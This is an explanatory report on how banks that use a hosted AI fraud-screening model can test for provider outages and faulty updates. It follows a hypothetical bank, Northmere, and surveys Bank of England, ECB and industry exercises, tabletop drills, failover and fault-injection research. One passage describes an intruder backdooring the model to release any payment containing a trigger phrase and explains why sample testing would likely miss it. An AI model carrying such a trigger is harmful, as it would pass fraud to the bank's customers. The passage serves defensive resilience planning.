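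Other firms may disconnect too. In a cyber attack, the attacked firm and the firms that deal with it each decide whether to stay connected. If another bank heard that Northmere's model was releasing fraudulent payments, it might hold every payment from Northmere for extra checks. Payments would then be late even though Northmere's systems were all working, and its investigators could do nothing about it. A facilitator could introduce this with a single inject, a call from another large bank on the first afternoon.

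After the 2022 test, Breeden and Mackinnon encouraged the industry to write playbooks so that firms can predict how others will act, and to delegate decisions in case a committee cannot agree quickly enough. They also asked firms to review how they would act together outside business hours. The order that removed Claude Fable 5 came at such a time, reaching Anthropic after 10pm London time on a Friday.

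The 2024 test found that the people who speak to customers first, such as relationship managers, may not know their own firm's contingency plans. At Northmere, branch staff could easily promise that payments will go out "once the system is back" when nobody knows whether it will come back.

### Who can say that it is safe to return?

Participants in 2024 acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than both their own tolerances and the FPC's allowed. The same problem arises in Northmere's card, where the provider says at hour 72 that it has found no sign that the intruder altered the model, but no outside party has confirmed this.

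Suppose Northmere's policy requires an independent check that takes two days, and investigators work alone until hour 120. By then they have sorted 23,200 of the 36,000 alerts that arrived more than 48 hours earlier, so 12,800 payments are still waiting past the 48-hour limit.

The check would be difficult. A security firm can examine the provider's computers for signs of an intruder, if the provider lets it in, but it can't work out from a model's weights how the model will treat every possible alert. Northmere can run 1,000 old alerts through the model in a few minutes, which would expose a general decline in its performance. But an intruder might have trained the model to release any payment that contains a certain phrase. If one alert in 10,000 contained that phrase, there would be less than a 10% chance that the 1,000 included one.

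Northmere's best option may be a partial return, with the model sorting only alerts on small payments to people the customer has paid before, and investigators sorting everything else until the independent check is complete. If the model cleared 300 of these alerts an hour, oldest first, and the investigators kept sorting 200, the queue would stop growing. The longest wait would stay at about 45 hours, just inside the limit, provided enough of the backlog consisted of alerts of this kind.

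Every bank that uses the provider would need the same assurance, so sharing one inspection would save time. But if the inspectors were wrong, all the banks would return to a compromised model together. CMORG is defining best practice for reconnecting, though the Bank's letter discusses this for financial infrastructure rather than models.

### Exercises in Europe and America

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, tested many more firms at once. In 2024 it gave 109 banks a scenario in which a cyberattack got past every preventive measure and severely damaged the databases of their core systems, as Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* reports. The banks had to activate emergency procedures and contingency plans, then restore normal operations, according to FF News' *European Central Bank to stress test banks’ ability to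 recover from cyberattack*.

The ECB made an enhanced assessment of 28 of the banks. It asked them to carry out an actual recovery test of their technology, and supervisors visited them on site. These tests and visits provide stronger evidence than a workshop can.

The ECB concluded that there was "room for improvement". It wanted to see how well individual banks would cope, so the test provides little evidence about whether all 109 banks could find help in the same week. The ECB also assumed that each bank owned the system it had to repair, but banks do not own the hosted models they use.

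In the United States, SIFMA, the trade body for securities firms, has run the Quantum Dawn exercises since 2011. The seventh, in November 2023, simulated an outage at a critical third-party provider, making it the closest American counterpart to an exercise on losing a model provider. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* reports that the eighth round found the sector confident in its resilience, although some members needed to understand certain systemic risks better. That confidence is weak evidence of resilience because SIFMA is reporting on its own members. One theme of that round was AI as a tool for attackers and defenders.

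FS-ISAC, which financial firms use to share information about threats, scheduled a half-day tabletop exercise for 3 November 2025 on a disruption at a cloud provider. Amazon's cloud failed two weeks before that date, so participants had a recent example to draw on.

### The programme for 2026 and 2027

The scenarios in the UK's market-wide simulations, known as SIMEX, have gradually moved towards failures of shared technology. The 2018 exercise simulated a prolonged and broad cyber attack, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019). The 2024 exercise simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart, according to the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024). In October 2026, CMORG simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which reports on the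 Bank's November *Financial Stability Report*.

The Bank of England's CORST26 stress test uses a matching scenario. It is part of a series that began in 2022 under a different name. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says that the 2026 test began in April, will run throughout the year and will produce published findings in summer 2027. Future tests can also look beyond payments and settlement, for example at lending or insurance claims.

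In December 2026, financial authorities will rehearse coordinating their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The 2027 CORST will also include a frontier-AI scenario. Business Quarter describes both exercises mainly in terms of cyber incidents.

*G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers have approved a similar plan for tabletop drills on frontier AI, with scenarios much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers already model.

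| Exercise | What goes wrong | Does an AI service fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2022 | An attacker alters payee data at two firms | No |
| Bank of England, 2024 | An attack casts doubt on settlement data | No |
| ECB, 2024 | An attack damages each bank's core databases | No |
| SIMEX 24 | An infrastructure failure forces the sector to shut down and restart | No |
| SIMEX26 and CORST26 | A cloud provider suffers a disruption | Not as the subject; models that run on that cloud could fail with it |
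| UK authorities, December 2026 | Several frontier-AI cyber incidents happen at once | Not in the published plan |
| G7 drills | Attackers use frontier AI against banks | Not in the published plan |
| CORST, 2027 | Frontier AI leads to cyber incidents and disrupted services | Not in the published plan |

None of these exercises is designed around the failure of an AI service. The 2027 scenario could change that, since Business Quarter says the scenario will examine "AI-related operational disruption", which could include a provider's collapse.

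The authorities have good reasons to start with attackers. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to research by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. UK Finance (2026) interprets the Bank's July report as a warning that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

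The cloud exercises cover part of what would happen if a model provider failed. If Northmere's provider rents its computers from the cloud company that fails in the exercise, the bank loses the model too and learns something about its fallback. But a model can also become unavailable while the cloud keeps working, as happened when the US government ordered Fable 5 off the market. And because a cloud outage is obvious, rehearsing one gives a bank no practice at noticing that a model has got worse.

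An AI failure would be easy to add to the 2027 test. The scenario could have an attacker use frontier AI to break into a model provider, which then takes its model offline for every customer. This resembles the event on Northmere's card and would let the Bank study a cyber attack and the loss of a provider in one exercise. The scenario is plausible because attacks through suppliers are common. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services*.

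Such a scenario would also meet a request that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, made as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that cross borders. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers, he asked firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

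### Has the Bank been too slow?

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said that the Bank and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests, and that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

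Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank of England on 1 April and rejected the charge. Her letter lists discussion papers, principles for managing models, the AI Consortium, roundtables with firms and the survey of AI use. The Bank agreed with the committee in principle on stress tests. It said it was already analysing how AI might affect the economy and core markets, in addition to its work on AI scenarios for operational tests and its research on trading agents.

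Much of that list is monitoring and advice, which does little to answer the committee's criticism. The plan for 2027 answers it better because it commits the Bank to a test. But the criticism still seems fair when it comes to AI provider failures. The FPC lists operational risks from AI service providers among its four areas of concern about AI, and the Bank has not yet announced an exercise on them.

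The Bank has to start testing the failure of a model provider before firms' dependence becomes dangerous. Its best defence for waiting is that the danger was not yet systemic. In its letter, the Bank wrote that the evidence suggested financial firms had not adopted generative AI or AI agents in ways that would threaten the system, and testing the loss of something that few important services need would waste everyone's time. But the Bank also expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and these tests are slow. The PRA announced the 2022 test in December 2021, and firms received the findings 15 months later. CORST26 will take at least 14 months. At that pace, a test of a model provider's failure that began today would report in early 2028.

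The stress tests the committee wanted might not cover a model outage either. They were meant "to build firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks", and the Bank could do that with an exercise on falling share prices or trading agents. Such an exercise would not show Northmere what happens to its payments when the model stops.

### What designation requires

When Breeden wrote to the committee, the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties. It has since designated four cloud providers, which mostly meets the committee's demand on cloud providers with a few weeks of the year left. The committee's demand on AI providers remains largely unmet. The Bank's letter says that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability.

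The cloud companies also sell access to models, but designating the companies does not necessarily bring those models under close oversight. The most demanding rules apply only to services whose failure could threaten the financial system, so regulators could reasonably apply them to Amazon's data storage but not to its resale of Claude.

A designated company has to test whether it could keep those services running through a severe but plausible disruption. It must also rehearse its incident-handling plan with a sample of the firms it serves. The rehearsal could be very useful to a bank like Northmere, which otherwise has to persuade a much larger company to take part in its own test.

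The sector-wide stress test, CORST, is voluntary even for the systemic financial firms that the Bank invites in rotation. Institutions the Bank does not regulate take part as observers and advisers. The regulators can give directions to a designated company, so they could probably require one to join if necessary. They have no such power over a model developer outside the regime, but they could invite one as an adviser. The developer might well accept, since its customers would be planning for its failure whether or not it attended.

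The EU has designated more companies, naming 19 in its first list of critical technology providers, published under DORA in November 2025. The list included the same four cloud groups, along with telecoms companies, data centre operators, consultancies and suppliers of financial data, but no stand-alone model developers. A year later, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

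DORA also affects suppliers through their contracts, whether or not they are on the list. If a supplier supports a critical function, its contract must require it to cooperate when the bank has to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which hired experts attack live systems. An EU bank could use that clause to include a model developer in a simulated attack, but it would have to negotiate separately to rehearse the developer withdrawing the model or releasing a faulty update.

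## What can tabletop exercises not show, and what do live tests add?

Northmere could hold a tabletop exercise next week, while a rehearsal with a model developer could take the bank months to arrange. A tabletop exercise needs a scenario card, a facilitator and a dozen people for an afternoon, and it puts no customer's payment at risk.

A tabletop exercise like this is good at exposing confusion over who decides and who talks to whom. When the facilitator announces that the provider has shut down, Northmere's heads of fraud and technology each say that the other has the authority to start the fallback. The emergency number in the plan belongs to an account manager who left the provider in the spring. The fraud team intends to borrow 20 people from customer complaints, but that team's plan for the same outage has all of them answering phones. Each problem could cause hours of delay in a real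 outage, and managers can fix all of them within a week.

Emergency planners often recommend a tabletop exercise before anything more ambitious. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) adds that participants tend to value the conversation between organisations most.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on tabletop exercises comes from health care and disaster planning. Researchers there often sort the effects of training into four levels: whether participants liked it, whether they learned anything, whether they later behaved differently at work, and whether their organisation got better results.

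*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies. Ten recorded participants' reactions, ten recorded what participants had learned, and eight scored their performance during the exercise. Only two looked at behaviour afterwards, and three at results for the organisation. The paper cites an earlier review of 70 medical tabletop studies, which also found that evaluations concentrated on reactions and learning.

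Even two is a generous count. One study followed 16 participants in a Swedish course and reported the jobs some of them took on afterwards, such as coordinating their department's emergency planning. The other is Skryabina and colleagues' study of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. The scenario Prashanth and colleagues list for it comes from an exercise that Skryabina and colleagues do not class as a tabletop.

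The quality of the research is also uneven. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, most of them about tabletop exercises. Ten evaluated a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Many of the lessons came from people reflecting on exercises they had designed.

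*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) identified 140 papers in cybersecurity education and examined 14 in detail. Most of that research covered exercises whose organisers did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned. Wider reviews of disaster training report similar gaps. *Preparing medical first responders for crises* found that fewer than a third of studies measured performance. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, which covers 29 papers, describes exercises as an excellent tool but recommends evaluating them more rigorously.

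There is reasonable evidence that people like tabletop exercises and learn from them, but very little on whether they handle emergencies better afterwards. Disasters are rare, so researchers seldom get the chance to check.

### Two exercises and a bombing

On 22 March 2017, 108 health officials and staff in Manchester, mainly commanders, took part in a tabletop called Exercise Elsa. They spent a day discussing how they would respond to a disaster with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff worked in real time through an imaginary attack on Manchester airport. They sent 187 simulated casualties to hospitals under a new distribution plan, and the hospitals had to sort the patients and plan their care. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the health service used the same plan.

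Skryabina and colleagues surveyed the responders. Five of the 13 who had attended Elsa (38%) said it had made a difference to their response, and 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates (86%) said the same of Socrates. Eight people had attended both.

The gap is large, but the sample is small and people chose whether to reply. Most respondents had done hands-on work that night, which Socrates rehearsed and Elsa mostly did not. Those who had attended either exercise felt better trained than those who had attended neither, yet the two groups rated their own performance about equally. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence strong and objective, which overstates what a survey of opinions can show.

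The interviews are more persuasive because responders named specific things they did differently. One had learned from the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and did so on the night. Another described a problem with blood supplies that staff had found in the exercise and fixed before the bombing.

Socrates was also less realistic than it sounds, because it used a low-fidelity simulation, the Emergo Train System, and nobody moved a real patient. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* that such simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale drills, at much lower cost. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from people doing their own jobs under time pressure. Northmere can arrange that with old alerts and a few ordinary shifts.

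### What an afternoon of talking leaves out

In a tabletop exercise at Northmere, a bank, the facilitator asks what happens after the model fails. The head of operations says that the second model takes over within half an hour. Nobody in the room can contradict this, and the exercise report lists the second model as a strength. But the bank last tried the connection in January, and its access key expired in October, so the second provider would refuse every alert.

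The participants also skip most of the work. They cover 72 hours in an afternoon and assume that investigators sort 200 alerts an hour throughout. At that rate, the bank passes. But people may slow down after two long shifts. If the team sorts 200 alerts an hour on the first day and 150 after that, the first payment would exceed the 48-hour limit at about hour 70, two hours before the model returns. Timed shifts would show some of this slowdown if the same people worked several in a row.

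It is even harder to test through discussion whether staff would notice a fault. Once the facilitator has announced it, everyone interprets the remaining clues correctly. In a real incident, investigators might welcome a shorter queue without suspecting that something was wrong.

The provider usually doesn't attend either. Northmere's purchasing manager plays the provider's support desk, answers immediately and agrees to restore the old version by evening. In a real outage, the bank would be one of thousands of customers calling that desk. The purchasing manager is also unlikely to keep refusing a colleague's request in front of the chief executive. If the provider won't send anyone, an outsider told to be unhelpful would be better.

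Facilitators tend to base scenarios on the most recent failure. After the provider changed its answer format in June, Northmere might run two exercises in which the answers become unreadable, which would prepare its staff mainly for that failure. The order of events is usually fixed as well. Vykopal and colleagues found that research deals mostly with exercises in a linear format, where the next inject arrives regardless of what participants decide. On Northmere's card, a newspaper names the bank at hour 20 even if managers told customers everything at hour 2, so the exercise can't show whether the early announcement would have helped.

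The written report may soften the results of an exercise. A first draft might read, "It took 50 minutes to find anyone willing to switch off the model," while the board's version might mention only "an opportunity to clarify escalation arrangements." Managers know that supervisors may read the report, and recent enforcement cases have highlighted the consequences of inadequate testing, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Outsiders see only the final version, so it is hard to know how often banks soften their results. Northmere could make softening harder by having the facilitator keep a timed log and attaching it to the report unedited.

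A tabletop exercise can also use a scenario that proves accurate in almost every respect and still lead to too little change. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials in Louisiana spent five days working through Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm with winds of 120 miles an hour. In the scenario, water came over the levees of New Orleans and more than a million people had to leave. Officials began to write plans for rescue and shelter, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up workshops. The plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise. The Manchester hospitals had only two months between their exercise and the disaster, but they used that time to make repairs. Northmere should set a retest date before the exercise ends, because otherwise the action list can remain unfinished until an outage occurs.

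### Replaying old cases, then cutting the connection

The FCA has told firms that desk-based testing alone is not sufficient, and that they should also consider simulations and failover tests, in which a backup takes over (JD Supra). The cheapest step beyond discussion is to replay old alerts with known outcomes. Northmere sends these alerts to the fallback at the pace they first arrived and leaves out anything the bank learned after the original decision.

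The alerts should be at least two months old, to allow for frauds that victims report late. Even then, the outcomes are incomplete, because the bank may never learn whether a payment that an investigator blocked was legitimate. The answers used to score the second model therefore depend partly on the old decisions, and a model that disagrees with them can look worse than it is. Northmere should ask an experienced investigator to review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which decision came from which model.

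A replay tests how accurate the fallback's decisions are, but not whether the software switches to it correctly. To test the switch, engineers build a working copy of the screening software, fill it with invented payments and block its connection to the provider. They should block it in several ways. Software handles an immediate refusal most easily. An error for sending requests too quickly is harder to handle, and no response is the hardest, because the software has to determine how long to wait.

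The most alarming result of a live test would be an empty queue, because it could mean that payments are leaving unchecked. If a programmer once set the software to release a payment whenever the model fails to respond in time, the bank would send out 500 unchecked payments an hour during an outage, all well within 48 hours. Managers at a tabletop exercise would probably never think to ask about this setting.

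Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, ran an experiment of this kind with conversations instead of payments. They made one provider fail partway through a conversation, sent the next message to another provider, and asked about a fact from earlier in the conversation. In 750 such events, the second model used the earlier fact 99.2% of the time when it received the whole conversation, and almost never when it received only the latest message.

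The comparison makes the solution look better than it is, because a model can hardly recall a fact that nobody sent it. This matters because the two work for a company that has built such a switching system. They themselves say that at least one common switching tool resends the identical request, which would normally include the earlier conversation. Northmere can still draw a narrower lesson from the result. The second provider returned a well-formed answer either way, so a test that only counts answers would have missed the loss.

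Their stress test with 100 simultaneous conversations is more informative. The software kept retrying at fixed intervals against a fallback that limited the number of requests, and the retries locked it out permanently. Making the software wait longer after each failure, with some randomness in the delay, solved the problem. Northmere could easily lock itself out in the same way. After four hours without a model, 2,000 alerts are waiting. If the software retries each one every 30 seconds, it sends 4,000 requests a minute, even though only about eight new alerts arrive each minute.

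A test on a copy of the system can miss a connection that exists only in the real one, such as a second route by which the summary tool still reaches the provider. It also can't show how the investigation team would cope with a failure, because nobody on the team has to work differently during the test.

### Moving real customers to the backup

The British digital bank Monzo tests its backup system on real customers. Its main systems run on Amazon's cloud. The backup, Monzo Stand-in, runs separately on Google's cloud and provides basic functions such as card payments and bank transfers. According to AWS's *Boosting resilience using a multicloud strategy with Monzo*, the main system has more than 3,000 services and the backup has 18. Monzo sends about 500 customers a day to the backup when they open the app, and they can opt out if they need a function it lacks.

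Five hundred people are about one in 30,000 of Monzo's 15 million customers, but testing on that many can still find fairly rare faults. If a bug affected one customer in 1,000, a week of tests on 3,500 different customers would have a 97% chance of including at least one affected customer. However, a test on 500 people cannot show whether the system would cope with all customers at once.

That answer came in August 2024, when a major failure hit most of Monzo's systems for about an hour. The bank turned on every part of the backup for all customers for the first time, and people could still pay, transfer money and check their balances, according to Monzo. During another outage, which lasted two hours, one customer reported that basic functions worked but others were unsupported, and another said a subscription payment had failed, according to American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo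 banking services*. Daily tests can prove that the backup works as designed, but not that the design includes everything customers need.

Monzo wrote new software for its backup because it considers a bug in its own code at least as likely to cause a failure as an outage at its cloud company. This matters for Northmere because, if its first and second models receive alerts through the same screening software, a bug in that software disables both.

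Northmere could run a timed failover. At 10:00 one Wednesday, the software would move a tenth of new alerts to the second model for an hour, and engineers would time how long the first valid decision takes. This would test the switch but provide almost no evidence about accuracy, because only 50 alerts would move and about one would be fraud. If the test goes well, the bank would move half the alerts the following week.

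Live tests pose a small risk to customers. A half-hour test covers 250 alerts, about five of which are frauds. If the second model misses 8% of frauds and the first misses 5%, each test lets through an extra 0.15 frauds on average, or about eight a year if the bank tests weekly. Investigators could remove most of that risk by checking the payments that the second model would release, but this would take them about an hour and a half and slightly delay some payments.

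The financial sector already uses live tests in a related area, cybersecurity. The FCA explains that UK firms undergo live penetration tests under a scheme called CBEST, and that regulators publish the general lessons every year.

### Planting errors for people to find

The worst omission in a tabletop exercise is that it can't show whether anyone would notice wrong outputs. A test with deliberately planted wrong outputs, like Northmere's test of a faulty update, does show this. Recent experiments suggest that Northmere should not assume anyone will notice them.

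In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If Northmere's reviewers did no better, they would flag about 21 of 200 outputs on a normal day and 23 on a day when a faulty update had raised the error rate from 2% to 5%. That difference is too small for an alarm based on the number of flags to detect reliably. Judging a teaching video is more subjective than judging a payment, so the bank's reviewers may well do better, but managers would need to run a test with planted errors to find out by how much.

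The experts also did little about the errors, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Northmere should therefore record whether a reviewer who spots a bad decision reports it, and whether anyone acts on the report.

A bank that uses another model to do the checking may still miss errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of adding a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined systems may also have raised a great many of them.

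How well an AI checker performs depends on its effort as well as its ability. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for a single wrong figure in a draft. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. A bank that limits its AI checker to a brief look at each alert to save money gets a much weaker check than its own trial may have suggested.

Northmere should plant omissions as well as plain mistakes. For example, a case summary could leave out the fact that the recipient's account was opened the day before. Seeded tests are limited to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

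### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means causing a failure deliberately to see how a system responds. Chaos engineering applies the idea to systems in real use, or close copies of them. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 sources on the practice and traces it to Netflix in 2008. Chaos experiments are designed to find weaknesses that appear only when part of a large system misbehaves, whereas ordinary software tests check that a program does what it should under expected conditions.

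Northmere's engineers would first define normal operation, for example that every alert gets a decision within a minute. They would then predict what a particular fault will do, inject it on a small scale, and stop as soon as a payment waits longer than an agreed time. The experiments are most interesting when the prediction is wrong. Suppose that one request in 50 never gets an answer, and the engineers expect to lose 2% of decisions. But the software has 20 connections to the model and no time limit, so each unanswered request occupies a connection forever. At 500 alerts an hour, all 20 are stuck after about two hours and sorting stops, even though the provider is still answering 98% of requests.

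Researchers have only recently begun to test AI agents systematically with injected faults. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) compares itself with six earlier sets of agent tests and finds that five had no fault injection and one had a little.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), has the most realistic choice of faults so far. They read problem reports from 1,774 public software projects that connect agents to outside tools, and made each kind of fault as common in the experiment as it was in the reports. The faults included error messages, wrong values, long delays and no response at all. They then gave 25 tasks to agents built on two open-weight models, one six times the size of the other, in three software frameworks. The experiment had 1,350 runs, including repeats and fault-free comparisons.

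With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. Monitoring only whether the agents finished would have made the problem look minor. The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one.

The size of the fall needs careful interpretation. More than 90% of the injected faults were permanent, because people rarely report a problem that fixes itself. No agent can do everything a task requires if a tool it needs never works, so part of the fall would have occurred even with a perfect agent. Both models are also well behind the best now available, and another AI model marked the answers.

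Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into the messages that agents send one another. They ran more than 29,000 trials across 100 tasks and applied 15,882 faults, of which about 80% ended in failure. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of a problem. When the fault removed part of a message, that share rose to 76.2%.

How the agents were organised mattered far more than which model they used. Agents in a flat arrangement completed 53% of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3% for agents in a chain or a hierarchy. The flat arrangement did better mainly where a later agent could still find the missing evidence another way. On matched cases, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of failures, while switching models fixed less than 5%.

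This suggests an easy and worthwhile experiment for Northmere. Before a customer's record reaches the model, engineers delete the line showing that the phone number changed yesterday. The rest of the record looks normal, so the model may release the payment and report no problem. If it does, the bank could give the model a second way to look up recent changes, which would probably help more than buying a better model.

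Neither experiment changed the model's own answers, which is what a faulty update does. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier tool, AgentChaos, that injects faults by changing those answers. Northmere could do the same in its test copy by intercepting the model's decisions, reversing a few, and checking whether the downstream software flags them.

### Where live tests run out

Live tests cost money, but may cost less than banks expect if the backup is simple. Monzo says its backup costs about 1% as much to run as its main system, and estimates that a full duplicate could have doubled its costs. Staff time is more expensive. Northmere can replay a month of alerts through a second model overnight, but a live three-day test of its investigators would take them off real fraud cases for three days.

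Language models also vary from run to run, so one clean result proves little. Suppose a fault makes the model release a fraudulent payment in 20% of runs. A single run would miss the failure four times out of five, and engineers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Iannillo and colleagues repeated every task three times but could not reproduce a run exactly, even though they used a repeatable random sequence to select the faults.

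No bank or financial regulator could justify a test that switches off a provider the whole sector shares, because hospitals, shops and private users depend on it too. Ten banks could instead agree to block their own connections to it for the same hour. But if all ten then moved to the same second provider, the surge in traffic might harm that provider's other customers. If each moved only 1% of its traffic, the exercise would be safe but would not test whether the second provider could handle the full load.

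In June, the AI Consortium's contagion group suggested that supervisors should ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain AI's behaviour, as well as whether each firm can deploy it safely, according to Bank of England minutes. The sector can rehearse its response to a shared provider's failure only in parts, and has to combine the results by calculation.

Northmere doesn't need the most demanding method for every question. A tabletop exercise or a spreadsheet would reveal several of its most likely weaknesses, and the table gives the least demanding method that could detect each one.

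| Failure | Possible weakness | Cheapest method that can detect it | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a provider | Nobody knows who may start the fallback | Tabletop exercise | Whether the fallback works |
| Loss of a provider | The fallback is too slow or misses too many frauds | Replay of old alerts, with staff working in real time | Tiredness after several days; a surge at the second provider |
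| Loss of a provider | The software stalls, or releases payments unchecked, when the model doesn't answer | Blocking the provider in a test copy | Connections that the copy lacks |
| Faulty update | Reviewers do not notice bad decisions | Seeded wrong outputs | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Faulty update | Nobody knows who may stop a model that still works | Tabletop exercise, with the fault announced | Whether anyone would have noticed the fault |
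| Same error at many firms | The firms' models miss the same frauds | Replay of the same alerts at every firm | Scams that do not exist yet |
| Same error at many firms | The firms all count on the same spare staff or capacity | Adding up their written fallback plans | Dependencies missing from the plans |
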